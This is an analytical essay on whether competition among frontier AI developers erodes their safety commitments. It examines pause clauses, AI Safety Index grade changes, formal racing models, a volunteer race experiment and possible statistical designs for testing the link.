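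OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. As METR quotes it, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards even during development. A Future of Life Institute reviewer objected that the framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors".

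OpenAI published that version in April 2025. In July 2026, the institute listed OpenAI among the companies retreating from their commitments, but this text was already public when the institute collected evidence for its two previous editions. It therefore can't be a new retreat in 2026 or explain a change in OpenAI's score since December 2025.

Meta promised in its earlier framework to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. That promise already depended on other companies, because a model reached the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model would not meet that condition if a rival's model could enable the same scenario.

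In April 2026 Meta published a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The institute's reviewers found that Meta had backslid on its pause commitment. They also thought the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk" and gave the board no power over deployment decisions. However, Meta now covers loss of control, which METR had not found among the risks in the older framework.

One reviewer said Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. The company also judges some dangerous capabilities against what "widely available" models can already do.

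These clauses can reinforce one another. Suppose Larkfield tests each model for ten weeks but allows itself to do less if a rival does. A rival cuts its testing to six weeks, so Larkfield does too, and a third company then cites both to justify testing for four weeks. Each can truthfully claim that it added little to the existing risk. Stelling and colleagues report the opposite concern from the Frontier Model Forum, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

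Companies attached the same condition to their more recent support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

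### Why Anthropic's framework grade rose

In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute raised the Safety Frameworks grade for two of the four companies that it said had weakened their pause commitments. The table compares that edition with the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Framework that reviewers read in 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
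|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.2, 29 April 2026, and the Frontier Compliance Framework | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Version 1.1, July 2025, and the new framework of 7 April 2026 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | D+ | D |

The grading sheets help explain Anthropic's rise. Under risk identification, reviewers could read Anthropic's Compliance Framework, which counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and which also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Williams and Freund described the framework as recent in early 2026, so the December reviewers probably did not have it. Anthropic wrote it to meet its legal obligations, so it is weak evidence of a change of attitude. The sheet also credits the new Risk Reports with explaining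 how models might cause harm.

Reviewers also praised Anthropic's accountability, citing an executive responsible for the policy, third-party checks on whether the company follows its procedures, and outside reviews of Risk Reports. Only the outside reviews were new, since version 2.2 of the policy already had the other two.

A pause commitment has little weight against all this. The institute borrowed SaferAI's structure, in which the commitment counts for 3.25% of a framework. Suppose that a reviewer used the same weights and lowered it from A to F:

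4.0 × 0.0325 = 0.13 points off the domain score

If the same reviewer raised two of the four indicators by one grade step each, perhaps for the Compliance Framework and the outside reviews, the gain would be larger:

2 × 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.15 points

The grade would then rise even though the company had withdrawn its most important promise. The institute's reviewers choose their own weights, so the reviewer who condemned Anthropic's retreat may have lowered its grade a great deal, but averaging the grades would hide that. The underlying score may also have risen only slightly, because a move from 2.69 to 2.70 turns a C+ into a B-.

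xAI's row is useful for a different reason. Its framework had not changed since August 2025, so a new promise or a broken one in the text cannot explain the lower grade. Stricter grading could, as could the missing survey answers.

### What a stated reason is worth

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its general pause commitment is better evidence of race pressure than any change in the scores. The company decided what to promise, and it says it could not keep the promise alone because rivals might continue. But the explanation is only about the promise and does not cover how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

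Blaming competition could also be an excuse, since it sounds better than admitting that a pause would upset investors. One check is whether the company acts as if it believes its explanation. Williams and Freund argue that a company with a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation that binds everyone, and that Anthropic seems to be doing less than its own reasoning requires. They acknowledge that the political environment makes this difficult.

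Companies may also leave competition out of their stated reasons when it did play a part. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not warrant protection against them. It put the standard into effect that same month. A sceptic would suspect that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet the original one in time, and the changelog is not enough to tell whether that is true.

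Weakening a commitment can sometimes improve safety. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had left teams too little time for thorough testing. A coder should still record this change as "weakened", since the company promised to do less, and note separately that it might improve safety. Otherwise the coder's opinion of each change will influence the codes.

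The records also need follow-up, because removing a pause commitment affects what a company does only when its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's new policy may help. It requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones, and what they mean for the level of risk. Anthropic writes these reports itself and can redact them, but they could provide a dated series on what a company did, which no scorecard has.

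## Testing whether competition explains the changes

A company's score may fall after competition intensifies without competition being the cause. To test the link, a researcher needs a prediction about which companies would cut their precautions under competition, and when. Models of technology races provide such predictions, though some of the predictions conflict.

### What the racing models predict

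Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of

capability − safety

wins. Its AI then works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a weak team can win by cutting precautions. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

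Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of disaster of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

and at that point no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.) With maximum enmity and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

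The table gives the probability of disaster at maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

In every pair of columns, disaster is more likely with more teams and less likely when capability matters more. Information about capabilities also tends to increase the danger, which surprised the researchers. There are exceptions, such as when teams know only their own capability and μ, the importance of capability, is very high. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a large race.

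The most useful result for a test with scorecards is that which teams cut their precautions depends on what they know about each other's capability. When teams know only their own capability, the weakest are the least careful. When they know everyone's, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. At maximum enmity, a leader with a capability of 3.0 and a rival at 2.4 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the rival improves to 2.8, the leader drops to 0.2, because the rival could beat a more careful leader by taking fewer precautions. Real companies know only part of their rivals' capability, since companies publish benchmark results but keep their unreleased models secret.

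The predictions also depend on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his co-authors assumed a disaster would affect every company equally. In another racing model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), only the company that ignores safety bears the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that adding companies makes each one race harder, if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. But in Gan's model, companies choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable, while their safety effort stays fixed. In his main example, three competing companies go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and have far more time to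 learn how to make the technology safe. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set the strength of competition to match it.

The AI Safety Index has no indicator for how fast a company develops its models, so its scores could leave out the danger of a faster race entirely.

### A race between volunteers

Data from real AI races are scarce, so for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play companies in an online game. In each round, two paired players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20%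 chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points.

A winner who had taken risks could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing all their earnings from the game:

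0.60 × 6/9 = 0.40

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Their two main predictions, registered before they collected data, were that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than of 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

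The researchers found the result in the paper's title through exploratory analysis, by looking for patterns after their registered predictions had failed. The strongest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, but, in contrast, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The idea that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore still a hypothesis that needs further testing.

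The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would have required a group that developed the technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept competition constant and that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. Han also received funding for research on this subject from the Future of Life Institute, so the experiment and the Index are not entirely separate sources of support for the same claim. That is no reason to dismiss the results, especially since the researchers reported their failed predictions prominently.

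### Competition that improves safety

Companies might instead compete to look safer than their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded outside evaluators in a September 2026 essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. iAfrica reported that Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, also hopes his company's public tests will start a "race to the top".

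Customers could push in the same direction. A commenter in *ai arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, replied to Armstrong and his co-authors that development teams may have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, a bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks its clients' data, however capable the agent is.

The imitation in the experiment fits this prediction too. Players were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it, so caution, like recklessness, might spread from one company to another. But the players could see all their rivals' choices, while real companies see a rival's pledges and published results but not its internal testing. Caution might therefore spread only where outsiders can see it. In the first week of October, the companies whose leaders had praised Amodei's essay were still releasing new products.

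### An equation for the scores

A regression is a statistical method for estimating how several factors affect an outcome. It can test both predictions at once:

score = company effect + date effect + b × race pressure + c × disclosure + error

The company effect covers anything about a company that stays the same, such as its country or a long tradition of safety research. The date effect covers anything that changes every company's score by the same amount in one edition, such as stricter reviewers. Disclosure needs a separate measure, and the error term covers everything else. The test depends on b, the change in score for each additional unit of race pressure. It should be negative if competition is eroding safety and positive if there is a race to the top.

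The main difficulty is the date effect. If race pressure rises equally for every company and every score falls by 0.16 points, the reviewers may have become 0.16 points stricter while competition had no effect. Or competition may have lowered every score by 0.26 points while the reviewers became 0.10 points more lenient. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and adding more companies wouldn't help tell them apart.

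The regression can therefore learn about competition only from companies that face different amounts of it. Suppose that four exposed companies lose 0.3 points each, four sheltered ones lose 0.1 each, and the exposed companies faced one more unit of additional pressure. If disclosure hasn't changed, then

b = (−0.3 − (−0.1)) / 1 = −0.2

The 0.1 points that every company lost could come from the reviewers or from pressure on the whole industry. An estimate of zero for b would likewise show only that the exposed companies did no worse than the sheltered ones, so it couldn't rule out that safety eroded equally at every company.

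The disclosure term can also hide real erosion. A company that drops a test may publish less to conceal the change, and the regression could then attribute the lower score to disclosure. For the last two editions, a researcher would have only a crude measure of disclosure, such as whether a company answered the survey.

Eight companies and two editions give eight changes in score from which to estimate three quantities (the change in the date effect, b and c). That leaves five degrees of freedom for estimating the uncertainty, so one unusual company could determine the result.

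### Measuring race pressure

One possible measure of a company's exposure to competition is its distance from the capability frontier, such as the gap between its best model and the best model on a public leaderboard. This measure suits the prediction that companies take more risks when they fall behind, but not the prediction that leaders cut their precautions when a rival gets close, because the leader's distance is always zero. To test both, a researcher would measure each follower's distance from the leader and the leader's distance from the runner-up, and estimate separate effects.

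Distance is also an imperfect measure of pressure, because companies differ in how much they lose by falling behind. Google can pay for AI research with money from its other businesses, while a company that sells little besides AI models may lose its investors. A company that has stopped trying to catch up could also be far behind and under little pressure.

Causation can also run the other way. Spending six extra months testing a model will make a company fall behind, and skipping tests may help it catch up. Either would make companies near the frontier look less careful than those far from it, even if pressure from rivals made companies more careful. There could also be a common cause, such as a wave of resignations that weakens both a company's research and its safety work.

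It helps to measure companies' exposure to competition before the period in which their scores might change. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) does this for independent researchers who look for software security flaws. When some software companies gained access to a powerful AI model, they began finding flaws themselves and so competed with these researchers. Researchers who worked mainly on those companies' code were more exposed. The study measures exposure from earlier work and leaves a gap before the period it analyses, because a researcher chosen for an unusually productive month will probably find fewer flaws the next month even without the new competition.

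The same problem affects safety scores. A company that was lucky with its reviewers in December 2025 will probably lose points in July 2026, whatever its rivals do. For these two editions, exposure should therefore be based on rankings from before November 2025. Later changes in safety then couldn't affect the measure, although long-standing differences between companies would remain.

### What eight companies can show

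Before asking whether competition caused the latest fall in scores, it is worth asking how certain the fall is. The eight companies in both of the last two editions lost an average of 0.16 points. The standard deviation, which measures how much their changes differed, was 0.26. Dividing it by the square root of the number of companies gives the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average:

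0.26 / √8 = 0.09

For eight observations, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.36 standard errors on each side of the average. Before rounding, the standard error is 0.093, so the interval is

−0.16 ± 2.36 × 0.093 = −0.38 to +0.06

The scores are therefore compatible with a large average fall, no change or a slight rise. This interval is for the average change from all causes combined. The effect of competition is harder to estimate, because a researcher also has to separate it from the other causes.

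Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With only eight companies and this much variation, the comparison would reach that level only if the average change were at least about 0.3 points, roughly one grade step for every company. It would usually miss a true fall of 0.1 points, so the lack of a statistically significant change is not evidence that safety held steady. Detecting a fall of 0.1 points reliably would take more than 50 companies, far more than there are frontier developers.

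These calculations treat the eight companies' scores as independent, but the same panel graded them all, so one reviewer who became stricter could have lowered several scores at once. Seven of the eight scores fell. If the scores were independent and rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven would move in the same direction only about 7% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a general decline, but with a shared panel the seven falls can't be counted as seven separate pieces of evidence.

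The confidence interval has the same weakness. If the panel as a whole became 0.1 points stricter, the entire interval would be 0.1 points too low, and its width would give no hint of the problem. Suppose that a typical shift in the panel's strictness between editions is 0.1 points. Adding this uncertainty raises the standard error from 0.09 to about 0.14:

√(0.093² + 0.1²) = 0.137

Companies also react to one another, particularly if their frameworks have competitor clauses. And they are not a random sample, because the institute chose them mainly for the quality of their models. The interval is best read as a rough warning against overinterpreting small changes.

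### Did xAI and DeepSeek fall behind?

xAI lost 0.52 points between the last two editions and DeepSeek lost 0.55, far more than any other company. DeepSeek seems to fit the prediction about falling behind, since it had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose companies in April 2026. The institute did not describe xAI that way.

The result changes if exposure is measured earlier. Before the December 2025 edition, Meta was the company whose models had fallen behind, though the institute kept it in the Index. If falling behind makes companies less careful, Meta's score should have dropped by July. Instead it rose by 0.22, the only increase among the eight companies. Someone could therefore find support for the prediction by measuring exposure in April 2026 and choosing DeepSeek as the example, or find the opposite by measuring it in late 2025 and choosing Meta.

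DeepSeek's fall may have more to do with generous grading in the December edition than with a growing distance from the frontier, because only generous grading would also explain the company's 0.65-point gain in that edition.

Grading drift is a weaker explanation for xAI, whose score had not risen in December. Non-disclosure is a better one, since xAI stopped answering the survey. But it doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either time. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images can explain only a little of xAI's decline. xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December, which means it scored below 0.7 in that domain, so even a fall to zero there would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.12.

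A change of ownership or strategy could also explain the changes. In July 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) already used the name SpaceXAI, which suggests closer ties with Elon Musk's rocket company. A reorganisation can break up a safety team or leave nobody responsible for answering surveys, even if no rival has released anything. But owners may reorganise a company because it is losing the race, so these explanations overlap with race pressure.

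Law could also affect scores independently of competition. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled companies that have the option of developing AI safely only when a regulator is good enough to catch them if they don't. If companies behave this way, precautions could fall because enforcement weakened, or rise because a new law took effect, even if competition stayed the same.

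California's disclosure law took effect between the two editions. If it mainly changed what American companies did and published, they should have done better than the Chinese ones. The five American companies (including Google DeepMind, whose owner is American) lost an average of 0.08 points, and the three Chinese companies lost 0.30. The difference of 0.22 points fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because its standard error is about 0.18, so it could easily be chance. The July reviewers also received extracts from American state laws for the first time, which may have changed how they graded American companies.

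The political climate that Anthropic blamed when it weakened its pause commitment might have made American companies less careful in general. If so, they should have lost more points than the Chinese companies, unless the new law offset the effect. Eight companies are too few to separate the effect of the political climate from that of the law.

None of this rules out race pressure at xAI or DeepSeek. But each drop in score has at least one other explanation supported by some direct evidence, and the prediction about falling behind does not hold for Meta.

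### Stronger designs

#### Before and after a rival's release

A rival's sudden release is a more specific source of pressure than six months of general competition. Financial researchers already study such releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracks share prices around 29 major model releases, over periods as short as the release day and the day after. It sorts companies by how strongly their shares followed AI developments in the 13 weeks before each release, so the release itself can't affect the sorting.

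Share prices change every day, but the AI Safety Index comes out only twice a year, so a company may have responded to several rivals between editions. Hiscott and her co-authors reported new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta in a single newsletter. A better outcome to measure is one that companies decide for each launch, such as how many days outside testers had with the model.

Suppose that Larkfield normally gives testers 20 days, but only 12 when a rival has released a better model in the previous month. A company in a more sheltered part of the market goes from 20 days to 18 after the same releases. The estimated effect of the additional exposure is

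(12 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −6 days

Comparing Larkfield with the sheltered company helps to account for changes that affect everyone, such as faster testing tools. The comparison would still mislead if Larkfield had already planned a short test before its rival's release, or if the rival had rushed because it knew Larkfield was about to launch. Governments can also affect when models are released. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, so the delay before its public release is weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to rivals.

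#### Laws that bind some companies

A law that covers some companies and not others creates a comparison like the one between American and Chinese companies, but researchers could plan this one properly. For example, they could record precautions at covered and uncovered companies several times before and after New York's RAISE Act takes effect. If the two groups had been changing in parallel before the law, a sudden difference afterward would probably be due to it.

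This would measure the effect of the law, not of competition. To study competition, researchers would need a law that reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution by requiring it of several rivals at once. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A minimum testing period for every large developer would be a good case to study. If companies had been cutting their tests because of rivals, they should welcome the rule and perhaps test for longer than it requires. Disclosure laws are less useful here, since they can raise scores without changing any precautions.

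#### More frequent scores

Quarterly scores would help establish the order of events. If a company fell behind in March and cut its testing in June, competition could be the cause, but a change in its position in June could not explain a cut it made in March. With two editions a year, both events often fall in the same interval, so the scores don't show which came first.

Grading all 37 indicators every quarter would be expensive, but asking ten factual questions about each new model would be enough. More frequent scores wouldn't add independent companies, though, and a change in the panel would still affect every company's scores.

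#### Predictions fixed in advance

The racing experiment shows why researchers should publish their predictions before they see the data. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their predictions, so readers know that the planned tests failed and that the result about falling behind came later. Anyone who analyses the AI Safety Index after an edition appears can choose among six domains, several starting dates and many measures of exposure, and can probably find combinations that seem to support either side.

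Before the next edition, a researcher could publish a plan like this one:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Distance from the top model on a named leaderboard, on a date before the evidence period |
| Outcome | Ten listed testing practices, marked "yes", "no" or "unknown" |
| Companies | Those in both editions, including any that did not answer the survey |
| Prediction | Companies further behind will drop more of the practices |
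| Smallest effect that matters | One additional practice dropped for each unit of exposure |
| Rival explanations | Changes in law, ownership and survey response, recorded separately |

The plan should also state what the researcher will do if a company merges or releases no model. Eight or nine companies would still be too few for a firm result from one edition, but the researcher could apply the same plan to every later edition and combine the results.

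### What would count against the erosion claim

To be good evidence against erosion, an estimate has to be precise enough to rule out an effect that matters. An unchanged overall score or a statistically insignificant estimate would be weak evidence on its own. Suppose researchers decide in advance that a loss of 0.10 points per unit of exposure would be serious. A 95% interval for b from −0.40 to +0.30 would be inconclusive. An interval from −0.05 to +0.15 would be good evidence against a loss that large, provided that disclosure and grading had not distorted the comparison.

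Company records could provide a stronger test. It would be strong evidence against the claim that competition is eroding precautions if auditors found that the companies most exposed to competition had maintained their testing hours and outside access over several years, even just after a rival released a better model. The evidence would be stronger still if those companies had added more precautions than companies facing less competition.

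Competition could have affected every company equally, in which case comparing companies would not reveal its effect. Supporting that explanation would take evidence that precautions had fallen across the industry, and a reason to attribute the fall to competition rather than to something else that changed at the same time. Falling scores can be evidence that competition is eroding safety only if some other pattern, such as steady or rising precautions, would count against that claim.
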